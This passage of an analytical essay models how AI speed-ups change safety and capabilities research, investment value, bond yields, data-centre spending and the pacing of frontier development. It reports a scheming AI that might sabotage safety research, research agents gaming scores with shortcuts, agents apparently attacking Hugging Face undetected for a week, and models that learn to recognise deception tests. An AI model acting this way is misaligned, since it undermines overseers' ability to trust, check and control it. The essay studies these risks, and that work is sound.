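If safety research were 60 per cent specified experiments, which AI made ten times faster, and 40 per cent formalisation, which it made twice as fast, the whole would speed up by about 3.8x, close to the 4x in the opening example. Even if the experiments were instantaneous, the speed-up would be only 5x. Africa reports that three of his team's five research agendas still lack the right precise questions, but admits that there is little quantitative evidence on how good AI is at formalisation.

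His forecast for mathematical theory may already be too cautious. In March 2026, he expected AI to automate well-specified theory 6 to 12 months later than machine-learning experiments. At the time, the best model solved 37.5 per cent of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version in September. Proving theorems may therefore not hold safety research back for long, but somebody still has to work out which theorem would show that an AI system is safe.

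Distrust would slow safety research more than capabilities research. A scheming AI system might willingly help build a more powerful successor, but it would have a motive to sabotage research that could expose or correct it, so people would have to check its safety work more carefully. In *The Curve Bends You*, Zvi objects to automating alignment even if the AI means well. He argues that alignment is connected to almost everything, which makes it one of the hardest things for AI to get right, and that each generation of AI would amplify the mistakes of the last. His objection is more about the quality of automated research than its pace, but quality matters here because research that builds on a mistake doesn't count as progress.

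Companies will also probably put more effort into automating the research that earns them money. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* estimates that about 100 researchers worked full-time on catastrophic risks from AI when OpenAI introduced GPT-1, and about 600 did by 2025. They were still a small fraction of all AI researchers.

The best reason to expect safety research to keep up is that it needs less computing power. Suppose AI makes all the thinking and coding in a project 100 times faster. If capabilities researchers spend 30 per cent of their time waiting for experiments to run, and safety researchers spend 10 per cent, capabilities research speeds up 3.3x and safety research 9.2x. But if safety researchers spend a further 20 per cent of their time on human judgement that AI can't speed up, safety research also speeds up only 3.3x. A fairly modest need for human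 judgement can therefore eliminate its advantage.

Some safety problems have clear measures of success, so researching them takes much less judgement. Most of the direct evidence that AI can speed up safety research comes from such problems.

### What automated safety researchers have done so far

Owen Cotton-Barratt distinguishes three types of automated alignment work in a scheme outlined in Forethought's *Our research*. Empirical research is designing and running experiments. Conceptual research uses theory or judgement to improve people's understanding of what they are aiming for and how to achieve it. Direct work makes a particular AI system more aligned. AI could speed up these three types by very different amounts.

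In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues tested AI agents on an empirical research problem. The task was to find ways to train a strong model when its only teacher is a weaker one, which resembles the problem people will face if they have to supervise AI that is smarter than they are. The score is the share of the gap between the two models that a method closes, from 0 if the strong model does no better than its weak teacher to 1 if it does as well as if it had learned from the correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

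These results don't amount to a fourfold speed-up, because the researchers were adapting existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and worked for a combined 800 hours. When Wen and colleagues applied two of the agents' ideas to other subjects, one worked for both mathematics and coding, but the other worked only for mathematics. They also tried one of the best ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, but the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. They suspect they hadn't drawn out enough of what the larger model already knew, but the agents' methods may also have depended on peculiarities of the small models and the data.

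The agents also found ways to score well without solving the intended problem. On mathematics questions, they noticed that the most common answer was often right. On coding questions, they learned to group solutions by the AI model that wrote them, because some models were right more often than others. A human researcher might use the same tricks, but a company running thousands of agents would have to detect them on a much larger scale.

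Chen and colleagues provide evidence about direct work. They used agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, and also tested whether AI could help align a system more capable than itself. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 could choose the training examples but not invent new training methods. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and Chen and colleagues scored the results with Petri, a tool that puts a model through conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The best version scored 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the released Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5's best version needed only about 2,400 training examples, while published training pipelines for other models have used hundreds of thousands or more.

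This is an impressive result for 60 hours of work, but it covers only the ten failures that Petri tested for. Anthropic also acknowledges that nobody tested whether the improvements would persist after extensive further training on other tasks. The study is titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* on Anthropic's research blog, but the paper's title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures, which fits the evidence better. Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, found that an earlier agent also reduced failures of this kind, making models less likely to flatter users, show political bias or comply with one type of jailbreak.

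None of these experiments measures how much safety research speeds up relative to capabilities research. An AI system that can raise a safety score by trying hundreds of training methods can probably raise a mathematics score in the same way, and capabilities researchers have more scores to choose from. The experiments make a large speed-up more plausible for both kinds of research.

Researchers' own estimates are lower. In *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI*, an interpretability researcher estimated that 6 to 12 months of improvements to tools, without better models, could make their research three to five times as fast as it had been a year earlier. The team had been testing more than 20 variations of a training method on toy models. Agents could run these tests and discard the failures, leaving people to consider the most promising results. Two months later, the researcher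 cut the estimate to between 1.5 and 2 times. The team had moved on to real models, where each run took more than three hours instead of less than one, and the results were harder to interpret. They now spent more of their time thinking about which variations made sense.

These are one person's guesses, but the revision suggests that AI may speed up safety research less as that research gets closer to the systems that matter. Capabilities researchers also have to wait longer when they move to larger models, so the slower runs won't necessarily widen the gap between safety and capabilities research, though the harder judgements might. A commenter on the post doubted that agents were even the best way to save time, and expected to gain more from better software and smarter ways to choose experiments.

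Success on measurable failures is weak evidence that agents can do conceptual research. People had chosen the benchmarks for Chen and colleagues' agents, so the agents didn't have to ask whether a model could pass every test and still be dangerous. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to make more of their own judgements and did much worse.

There are two arguments that success could spread to conceptual research. Wen and colleagues suggest that a general method for training strong models with weak teachers would also help AI learn to do research whose results people can't easily grade. Their agents worked on this problem, though nothing they found has yet worked at production scale. The other argument is that people can often recognise a good idea when they see one, so they could train AI to produce more of them. Critics reply that this might work for a superhuman system, which could find whatever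 checkable ideas exist, but that a roughly human-level system might not find them with a realistic amount of training.

AI will probably speed up direct and empirical safety work about as much as comparable capabilities work, but it will probably speed up conceptual work less. If people can make powerful AI safe by fixing failures as they appear, the ratio of the safety speed-up to the capabilities speed-up could be close to 1. If they need a new concept first, progress will depend on how quickly they can develop it. With capabilities research at 10x and conceptual work at 2x, the relevant ratio would then be 0.2, however fast the experiments went.

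### How the cost of safety changes as research accelerates

Cotton-Barratt calls the extra investment developers need to stay safe a "safety tax". Progress in most technologies, such as solar panels, does little to speed up research or help developers coordinate. AI could do both, so earlier AI systems can change how much investment is needed to make later ones safe. Suppose that, when safety and capabilities research speed up equally, a company needs one safety researcher for every four capabilities researchers, or 20 per cent of its research labour. If capabilities research sped up 10x and safety research only 4x, it would need two and a half for every four, or 38 per cent. If safety research sped up twice as much as capabilities research, it would need only 11 per cent. These figures assume that doubling the labour doubles the research. With diminishing returns, a company whose safety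 research sped up less than its capabilities research would probably need an even larger share of safety researchers.

He expects making AI safe to take the most effort when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent. Systems about as capable as people would struggle to build their own power base or secretly run a leading AI laboratory. Strongly superintelligent systems could be very dangerous, but by then earlier systems should have worked out much of the theory needed to make them safe. It should also be possible to build minds that think safely by design and need little supervision.

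Safety and capabilities research are most likely to speed up by different amounts during a middle period, when AI may be superhuman in some fields and still weak in others. Before then, people do much of the work in every field, so no field can get very far ahead. Afterward, AI can do research of any kind, and people can choose how much of each they want. Safety could in principle get ahead in the middle period, but Cotton-Barratt thinks capabilities research is more likely to, because it has better measures and needs less philosophical skill.

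He does expect AI to develop one kind of philosophical skill before it becomes strongly superintelligent. This is the ability to reason well about factual questions that nobody can yet test, such as whether a new system would do something terrible. Researchers could train this skill using questions whose answers they know but the AI does not, so conceptual safety research might eventually catch up. A commenter was less hopeful, putting the chance that superintelligence would be philosophically competent by default at only 30 to 40 per cent, even if it was trying to do what its developers wanted.

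Cotton-Barratt is not very confident in this account, and a recent incident weakens one part of it. He argues that human-level systems would find it hard to pursue their own plans inside an AI company because the company would be watching for it. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI's agents probably carried out an attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, from 11 to 13 July 2026. OpenAI did not discover this until 20 July. The attack was very far from an existential catastrophe, but a company that takes a week to notice what its agents have done may have to face the safety tax sooner than he suggests.

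### Ways to improve the ratio

Wehner is most enthusiastic about building tools that automate safety research, but the same tools may also help capabilities researchers. If a tool makes both kinds of research 20 per cent faster, the ratio in the opening example stays at 0.4 and the deadline arrives sooner. If it makes safety research 50 per cent faster and capabilities research only 10 per cent faster, the ratio rises to 0.55, and safety researchers get 1.6 years' worth of work done before the deadline instead of 1.2.

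Better benchmarks are less likely to help safety and capabilities research equally, since a test for deception is of limited use to someone improving a model's coding. They also address safety's largest disadvantage in Wehner's forecast, which is weaker feedback. But to close the whole gap, safety's feedback score would have to rise from 3.4 to 7.7, slightly above the capabilities score of 7.5. Benchmarks alone are unlikely to achieve that, because some safety questions have no agreed measure.

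Chen and colleagues suggest ways to measure failures that nobody has a test for yet. An AI system could learn from earlier generations of models to predict which new failures the next generation will have. Another could turn a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a realistic test. They also propose training AI to predict the results of long experiments, so researchers run only the most promising ones. This could help with failures that take days to appear, but capabilities researchers could use the same technique.

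A company could give its safety researchers each new model before its capabilities researchers get it. In the opening example, one month of exclusive access would add four months' worth of safety research to the 1.2 years' worth, an increase of 28 per cent. If capabilities research sped up 1,000x and safety research 400x, the same month would add 33 years' worth of safety research. The company would also give up more capabilities progress as the speed-up grew. At 10x, it would lose up to ten months' worth, though less if its capabilities researchers kept working with the previous model. A company with a close rival might refuse unless the rival did the same.

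An AI company could also reserve some of its computing power for safety. In Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security*, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt recommend this for research that would help people cope with powerful AI. They also recommend collecting relevant data and making the tools easier to adopt, and argue that even a small speed-up could be decisive. Computing power isn't yet a great obstacle for projects like Wen and colleagues', since $1 million would pay for about 55 of them. It would become an obstacle if safety researchers wanted to run thousands of agents for months or experiment on the largest models, which is also when capabilities researchers would most want the same chips. A commitment made in advance would therefore be worth more if outsiders could check that the company was keeping it, since good intentions may not last. According to Transformer, OpenAI had a team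 in 2023 trying to build an automated alignment researcher, but the team later collapsed.

Safety researchers can publish records of their work without waiting for a company's permission. Wehner suggests releasing internal notes, failed experiments and transcripts of brainstorming sessions, which would show AI how researchers reach their conclusions as well as what they conclude. A shortage of data accounts for only 0.08 of the 1.24-point gap in Wehner's forecast. However, Africa reports that Anthropic blames the remaining obstacles to automating its own work on a lack of context and tools. If that is also true of safety research, good records could help more than the forecast implies. Researchers should be careful with records that describe how they test for deception, because a model trained on them might learn to recognise the tests.

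## Which capabilities projects and investments remain worthwhile?

A company that finds a better algorithm gains from it only until it would have had the algorithm anyway. Suppose a software improvement saves an AI company $200 million a year. If the company's AI systems would otherwise find the same improvement in two years, having it today is worth $400 million, ignoring interest. If they would find it in three months, it is worth $50 million. In general,

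Value of a result = yearly benefit × years until AI would have found it anyway

The time the project takes is subtracted from the second term. A team that needs six months to find the improvement gets 18 months of savings in the first case, worth $300 million, and no savings in the second case.

Suppose that the company would take four years to come across the improvement at today's pace of research, and that a speed-up begins at once. At 1.5x, the company would come across it in two years and eight months, so having it now is worth about $530 million. At 10x, having it now is worth $80 million, and at 1,000x, when the company would come across it in a day and a half, less than $1 million. If finding it now costs $100 million, the project makes sense at 1.5x but loses money at 10x.

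An improvement that speeds up research itself holds its value better. If it makes research 10 per cent faster and others take four years' worth of research to rediscover it, the company gains about five months' worth of research. The gain is the same whether those four years' worth take 32 months at a 1.5x speed-up or 35 hours at 1,000x. Early results also keep some value if the company uses them to gain something lasting, such as loyal customers, before others catch up.

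Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) raises the worry that automation might later make projects meant to benefit the public trivial to replicate. New methods can also make old work irrelevant without replicating it, as deep learning did to earlier translation software, so a carefully chosen dataset is a safer investment than software written around the quirks of one model.

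### What becomes scarce when research labour is cheap

When one input to research becomes abundant, the others usually become more valuable. The formula used earlier to estimate the speed-up from research labour and computing power also gives the value of an extra chip or researcher. If AI increases research labour a thousandfold and σ is 0.5, an extra chip adds about four times as much to research effort as before, and an extra researcher adds only a 250,000th as much. If σ is 1, which makes chips only a mild bottleneck, an extra chip adds about 32 times as much as before and an extra researcher about a 32nd as much. In both cases, chips become more valuable and ordinary research labour loses nearly all its value.

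Laboratories and other experimental facilities gain value in a similar way. A laboratory might be able to test 100 molecules a week while its chemists propose 200. If AI proposes 200,000, the laboratory can test only one in 2,000. If the AI ranks its proposals sensibly, the molecules tested will be much better on average, so each test is worth more. If the rankings are no better than chance, the extra proposals don't make the laboratory more valuable.

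Data that nobody can produce quickly gains value. AI can write any number of practice problems in mathematics, but it can't work out from first principles which of a factory's process changes reduced defects, or how a hospital's patients fared after ten years. A company that has recorded such results has data that a rival with better AI can't immediately copy.

Studies of ageing are an extreme case. Suppose researchers begin collecting blood samples from 5,000 people aged 60 in 2026 and follow them until they are 80. AI might reduce the design work from a year to an afternoon and later analyse the samples in a day, but the study would still take 20 years. If a 10x speed-up arrives in 2036, a rival can redo the previous decade's laboratory work within a year, but it can't collect samples from 2026. The larger the speed-up, the more research will be waiting for those samples. Forethought similarly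 recommends work that needs human input or experiments "on biological time-scales", because AI will automate it more slowly.

The study could still turn out to be a poor investment. AI might find a chemical marker that lets researchers predict after six months what the study would find in 20 years, or it might learn most of what matters from mice, which live only two or three years. But researchers would need long-term human data to check that the marker predicts how people age. Samples collected early would also be useful for that, so starting the collection now seems a better investment than paying now for an elaborate analysis.

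Energy is scarce because power stations and grid connections take years to build. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) attributes part of Amazon's expected spending in 2027 to commitments to supply OpenAI with two gigawatts of computing capacity and Anthropic with five. Five gigawatts is about the output of five large nuclear reactors. Spending more doesn't by itself bring such capacity sooner. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity.

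An investor who expects a very large speed-up also has to consider whether an asset will be ready in time. At a 10x speed-up, the available software improvements might run out within 7 to 19 months, on the estimates given earlier. A data centre that takes two years to build would open after that period ended, even if construction began when the speed-up did. The new systems would still need chips to serve customers, but only computing power that was already running would help the research. AI might also design chips so much better that older ones lost their value.

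With a speed-up of 1.5x, these distinctions hardly matter. A product that would have stayed ahead of its rivals for three years stays ahead for two, which is usually long enough to recoup ordinary development costs. Knowing what customers want and being able to tell whether a product is ready also keep most of their value. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI has so far increased coding activity far more than software releases, which suggests that these skills still limit output. Someone who chose a career or a product on the assumption of a 1,000x speed-up would give up a great deal if the true figure were 1.5x.

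### Investing in automated AI research

Automating AI research could be extremely profitable for the company that does it first. With a 10x speed-up, a three-month lead equals two and a half years of research at the previous pace. But the company's return leaves out most of the possible harm, because a company can't lose more than it has.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer worth $1 trillion can spend $10 billion on automating its research and expects $50 billion in extra profit. The project adds a 0.1 per cent chance of a disaster that would bankrupt the developer and cost everyone else $100 trillion, nearly a year of world output. The developer's expected loss from the disaster is $1 billion, so it expects to come out $39 billion ahead. Other people's expected loss is $100 billion. The project therefore makes the world worse off unless other people's expected gains, for instance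 from better medicines or cheaper software, exceed $61 billion.

Liability law could make the developer pay for smaller accidents, but not for one that costs a hundred times what the developer is worth. Competition adds to the problem because each company may want to automate AI research before its rivals do, even if it would rather nobody did it than everybody.

If a developer's rivals would automate their research two months later anyway, the developer brings the danger forward by only two months, and the risk it adds is much smaller than 0.1 per cent. But its extra profit is smaller too, because the rivals will soon have the same advantage. To be consistent, a company has to assume the same lead when it estimates its profits and the harm. The lower risk estimate also assumes that the rivals won't speed up in response.

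### Tools for judgement and coordination

In *AI Tools for Existential Security*, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt argue that some uses of AI are worth accelerating because they would help people deal with the dangers of AI itself. They describe three groups of tools. Tools for judgement include forecasting systems and reliable fact-checkers. Tools for coordination could help rivals find an agreement both would accept, or check compliance without leaking secrets. The third group targets particular dangers, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA that could be used to make a pandemic virus.

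In their view, such tools might be brought forward by a few weeks or months for the most profitable applications, and by many months or even years for neglected ones. They think this could be enough, because it often matters most that a protective tool arrives before the danger it protects against.

Suppose a tool could arrive at any time from 12 months before a danger to 12 months after it, with every date equally likely. Bringing the tool forward by one month changes whether it arrives before the danger only if it would otherwise have been less than a month late. The chance of that is one in 24, or about 4 per cent. If a 10x speed-up compresses the range to 1.2 months on either side, the chance that one month is enough rises to about 42 per cent.

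However, a gain of one month's research would shrink to three days at 10x, and the chance would again be 4 per cent. The larger figure applies only to gains in calendar time. These gains are most likely to come from jobs that AI can't speed up, such as collecting data, persuading governments to try a tool, or earning the trust of two sides that will have to rely on the tool. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt recommend several such jobs, and suggest that around 30 per cent of people working on existential risk should make such tools a focus.

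One commenter on the essay put the figure closer to 5 per cent. The commenter argued that companies will mostly build these tools anyway, because politicians and business leaders would pay for better forecasts and faster negotiations. People who care about existential risk should therefore supply data and feedback for automated safety research instead, in the commenter's view. Cotton-Barratt and Vaintrob's case withstands this objection only if the market is slow to provide the tools. Forethought suggests the market might take a year or two to catch up, a delay that would be decisive during a 10x speed-up but minor during a 1.5x one.

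A more serious objection is that building useful AI tools also advances AI in general, which brings its dangers sooner. According to the appendices, a negotiation tool is peripheral to AI progress. It might attract investment to AI, but it would also draw talented people away from improving the underlying models, so its net effect on timing should be very small. This argument is less convincing for tools that automate research, because methods that work in one field may help in others. For those tools, the appendices recommend weighing the benefit of having the tool earlier against how much better prepared the world would be if AI arrived later.

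If a tool lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point but brings dangerous AI forward by a month, it is worth building only if losing that month of preparation raises the chance by less than one point. This comparison is hard to make, but it rules out some projects. Coordination tools also carry risks unrelated to the pace of AI. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt warn that these tools could help a small group seize power, or encourage extortion by making threats more credible.

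### What interest rates reveal

Market prices may show what investors and savers expect from AI. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that if investors expected transformative AI soon, real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates would be high. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. People who expect AI to kill everyone also have little reason to save. In both cases, there are fewer lenders, so borrowers have to offer higher interest rates.

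Economists express the idea roughly as

Real interest rate ≈ impatience + yearly chance of extinction + θ × yearly growth in consumption

where θ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. With impatience at 1 per cent, no extinction risk and θ at 1, growth of 2 per cent a year gives a real interest rate of 3 per cent. Growth of 30 per cent, which Halperin and his co-authors have in mind when they speak of transformative AI, gives 31 per cent.

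Long-term interest rates should rise well before such growth begins, because a 30-year loan also covers the years after it starts. When Chow and colleagues first made the argument, real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come.

"Unlikely" leaves more room than it may seem. Suppose growth will stay at 2 per cent for 20 years and then may or may not jump to 30 per cent for ten. The formula gives these rates on a 30-year loan:

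| Chance of the jump | 30-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| None | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 5.1% |
| 90% | 9.2% |
| Certain | 12.3% |

A 10 per cent chance of explosive growth adds only a third of a percentage point to the interest rate. Investors value a future repayment about 16 times as much if that growth never comes as they do if it does, so they price the loan mostly for the ordinary case. A low rate is therefore good evidence that investors are not confident of explosive growth, but very weak evidence that they have dismissed it.

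Actual rates have risen. In a March 2026 interview, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (Mercatus Center, 2026), Halperin put the 30-year real rate in the United States at 2.75 per cent, the highest in 20 to 25 years. By 23 November it had reached 3.19 per cent, according to the German article *US-Anleihen* (2026). The rise is larger than the effect of a 10 per cent chance in the table, but it has other possible explanations. *US-Anleihen* cites the central bank's fight against inflation and the extra return that investors demand on long loans. Kiplinger's *AI Boom Pushes Bond Yields Higher* attributes the rise to heavy borrowing by technology companies, which would raise rates even if their new data centres turned out to be a mistake.

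*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025, since revised), by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, tries to isolate the effect of AI by examining bond yields around 30 model release dates between November 2022 and December 2025. Government bond yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They should have risen if the releases had made investors expect faster growth.

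The fall was concentrated around 17 releases after which forecasters on Metaculus expected general AI sooner. So investors seem to respond to AI progress, but it is unclear what they conclude from it. In the simplest model that Andrews and Farboodi use, the average release led investors to lower either their forecast of consumption growth, by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (a disaster that ends humanity or an age of unlimited plenty), by about 0.1 points, and both would be odd responses to good news about AI.

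The statistical evidence is also mixed. After a correction for the number of bonds tested, changes as large as those in the 15 trading days on either side of a release would occur by chance about 4 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for 30 days on either side.

Yields could also fall while investors expect faster growth. If most of the gains from AI go to people who own shares, everyone else may want safe bonds as protection. The abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a model of unequal households in which growth rises from 2 to 11 per cent and the safe interest rate still falls to near zero. Good news about AI might also improve the government's finances and so make its bonds safer. A further puzzle, from Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), is that yields fell around the release of closed models but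 rose around the release of models that anyone could download.

Bad news for AI companies can lower yields too. MarketWatch's *The bond market now has an even bigger fear than the AI fallout* (2026) reports that yields fell in October 2026 when AI shares dropped sharply and investors rushed into government bonds. A rise or fall in yields therefore can't show by itself whether investors have become more or less optimistic about AI.

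Savers who think the market is underestimating AI could borrow at fixed rates or avoid long-term bonds. If the real yield on a 30-year bond that pays everything at the end rose from 3 to 5 per cent, the bond would lose 44 per cent of its value. But betting on rising yields around each model release would have lost money on average. Halperin notes that faster growth may or may not raise share prices, and that a risk of extinction lowers them.

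None of these prices measures the research speed-up directly. Halperin thinks interest rates are evidence against growth of 30 per cent in the near future, but he says an expectation of 5 per cent growth would be hard to detect. AI research could go ten times faster for a year while the rest of the economy was still installing last year's systems. If investors expected that, long-term rates might barely change.

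### What data-centre spending reveals

Technology companies are spending as if they were much more confident than bond investors. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion on long-lived assets in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald. They expected to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the whole year, much of it on data centres and the chips inside them.

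Wachter and Wachter estimate what companies must believe for such spending to make sense. They add Oracle and put the five companies' spending at $381 billion in 2025, a forecast $755 billion in 2026 and perhaps $1,090 billion in 2027. The 2026 figure is equivalent to 2.4 per cent of US output, compared with a peak of about 1.5 per cent during the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s. They assume that companies keep investing until the last dollar just pays for itself. In their model, the best amount of capital rises with productivity, so the spending implies that companies expect productivity in the AI sector to become about 2.7 times as high.

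That increase alone would add about 5 percentage points to total growth in the US economy by 2030. Wachter and Wachter also allow for two more jumps of the same size, each with a 50 per cent chance. If both happen, the gain rises to 58 percentage points. Because the outcome is so uncertain, people in the model save more as a precaution, and the safe interest rate rises by only about half a percentage point. Heavy spending and moderate interest rates are therefore compatible, and neither has to reflect a mistake.

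The estimate assumes that companies are investing sensibly. Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* warns that the implied productivity gain is too high if they are overbuilding, or building early to keep rivals out. *Strategic wealth accumulation under transformative AI* quotes Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, predicting "overbuild" because everybody is going to race for energy and computing power. A race can make it rational to invest at a loss. For example, a company that expects to lose $20 billion by building a data centre will still build it if it expects to lose $50 billion in existing business when only its rivals build one.

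Even without a race, the same spending can reflect very different beliefs. Microsoft expected to spend about $170 billion in 2026. It would break even if it were certain of earning $170 billion from ordinary cloud services, in today's money, or if it had a 5 per cent chance of earning $3.4 trillion from automated research and a 95 per cent chance of earning nothing. An outsider who sees only the total can't tell these cases apart, and in the first the company doesn't have to expect any research speed-up.

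Shareholders may also disagree with the people who approve the spending. Large technology companies lost almost $900 billion in market value after publishing their third-quarter results, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Google, Meta and Amazon together spent $45.2 billion more in the quarter than their operations brought in, whereas a year earlier they had $36.4 billion left over. Some of the fall had other causes, including slower growth in Google's search business, but the companies' budgets still shouldn't be treated as the opinion of investors in general.

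How companies divide their chips between serving customers and AI research would be better evidence of the speed-up they expect than how many chips they buy. A chip that serves customers can pay for itself whatever the size of the speed-up, even if there is none. A company that turned away paying customers to run more AI researchers would be betting much more specifically on a large speed-up.

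## How much more caution does a larger speed-up justify?

Suppose an AI company finds that its newest system is unsafe, and that fixing it will take three years' worth of safety research. If AI has made safety research twice as fast, the company has to hold the system back for 18 months. At 10x it has to wait 3.6 months, and at 1,000x only 26 hours. People also need time to understand the results and decide what to do. If that takes two months however large the speed-up, the total wait is 20 months at 2x, 5.6 months at 10x and about two months at 1,000x.

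A larger speed-up therefore doesn't necessarily justify a longer delay, because each month of delay allows more research. But noticing the problem early becomes more urgent. If the company takes a month to notice it and continues its capabilities research in the meantime, its systems advance by two months' worth of research at 2x, ten months' worth at 10x and 83 years' worth at 1,000x.

### Fast research and slow institutions

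MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the intelligence explosion* (2025) that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. They don't think this requires AI that rapidly improves itself. Even if computing power stopped growing and algorithms improved more slowly than now, they would still expect something like a century of progress in a decade once AI can meaningfully substitute for human researchers. That is an average speed-up of 10x across technology as a whole.

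They expect such a period to raise one important, hard-to-reverse decision after another, including decisions about new weapons of mass destruction, autocracies that rely on AI, races to claim resources in space, and digital beings that may deserve moral consideration.

The history of nuclear weapons shows why the pace of research matters. Physicists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, the United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945, and countries began signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. If research had moved ten times faster and diplomacy at its usual speed, the bomb would have come only eight months after the discovery. The treaty would still have taken another 23 years, and in that time researchers would have made 230 years' worth of progress.

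MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people can't always leave the hard decisions to AI systems wiser than they are. Some decisions will come up before anyone has AI that is good enough to make them, or that people have reason to trust. Other decisions determine who controls the AI. If one official gains sole command of a country's most capable systems, the public can't rely on those systems for neutral advice about how to share power. AI could still help institutions work somewhat faster by drafting laws or finding compromises.

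Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, calls for faster action in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, where he compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. AI legislation has largely stalled in the United States, but Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that this could change when Democrats take control of Congress in January.

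The response time an institution needs follows from how much progress it can tolerate before it acts:

Longest acceptable response time = tolerable progress / speed-up

If a government wants to act before AI advances by another six months' worth of research, it has three months at a 2x speed-up, 18 days at 10x and about four hours at 1,000x. A legislature might manage three months in an emergency. Eighteen days would require a regulator that already has the legal power to intervene. Four hours would require someone inside the AI company with the authority to stop the work immediately, or systems that stop it automatically.

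### What a lead is worth

Suppose a company automates AI research three months before its closest rival. With a 10x speed-up, it can do 30 months' worth of research before the rival's speed-up begins. This assumes the rival has to develop its own AI researchers. If the rival steals the leader's AI researchers, or can buy access to them as soon as they are ready, both companies speed up together. The leader is then ahead by only three months' worth of research, which the rival can do in nine days.

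| Speed-up | Research the leader can do in three months | Lead if the rival speeds up at the same time |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | 6 months' worth | about 6 weeks |
| 10x | 2.5 years' worth | 9 days |
| 1,000x | 250 years' worth | about 2 hours |

A cautious company with a lead over its rival could stop capabilities research and work on safety until the rival caught up. If making the system safe takes three years of research at the normal pace, a three-month pause is long enough to do a sixth of that work with a 2x speed-up, five-sixths with 10x, and all of it with 1,000x. A three-month lead is therefore far more useful to a cautious company if the speed-up is large, provided that safety research speeds up too and nobody steals the model.

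A larger speed-up also makes it worse to fall behind. If a leader with a three-month lead pauses for four months, it ends up a month behind. That month equals two months of research at a 2x speed-up, ten months at 10x, and nominally 83 years at 1,000x. At 1,000x, the rival would probably have found all the easy software improvements before the leader resumed. A leader that is unsure of the size of its lead has to end its pause early or reach an agreement with its rival.

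### Spending the lead on safety

In Davidson's toy calculation, the chips that trained a human-level AI system could afterwards do the work of 40,000 researchers. Over a three-month pause, that would be 10,000 person-years of work. By Transformer's estimate, about 600 people worked full-time on catastrophic risks from AI in 2025, and they would need almost 17 years to do as much work.

The company might not be able to use all of this labour. If each of those 600 people could supervise 20 AI researchers, the company could use only 12,000 of the 40,000, and the pause would yield five years' worth of the field's labour instead of 17. Duplicated work would further reduce the gain in progress, though good preparation would increase it.

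Some of what the company does during the pause could still help after it ends. The company could demonstrate the danger to its rival and to governments, which might persuade them to slow down as well. It could also share its safety methods with the rival, so that less would go wrong if the rival caught up.

A company that paused would have to pay for an enormous amount of computing power while holding back its best product. If it released the product to cover the cost, competitors could learn from it. Managers would also have to choose the right moment to pause, because pausing too early would waste the company's lead and pausing too late would mean putting thousands of dangerous AI systems to work on safety. They would find it easier to give up the profits if they had committed to doing so years before.

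### Proposals to pace the frontier

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI development. According to Fortune (2026), they wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to do this.

The signatories wanted "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they did not ask for a pause. Such an option can be worth having even for someone who expects a small speed-up, because governments never have to use it if the speed-up turns out to be 2x, but they won't have time to invent ways of checking one another's data centres once a 10x speed-up has begun.

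According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the main obstacle to slowing down is that a company that does so alone would fall behind its competitors. A larger speed-up makes it more tempting to keep going, because a month's head start yields more research.

Amodei set out a plan in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposes three steps:

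- AI companies give independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that outsiders can verify what the companies promise;
- companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where competition law might forbid such agreements;
- democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

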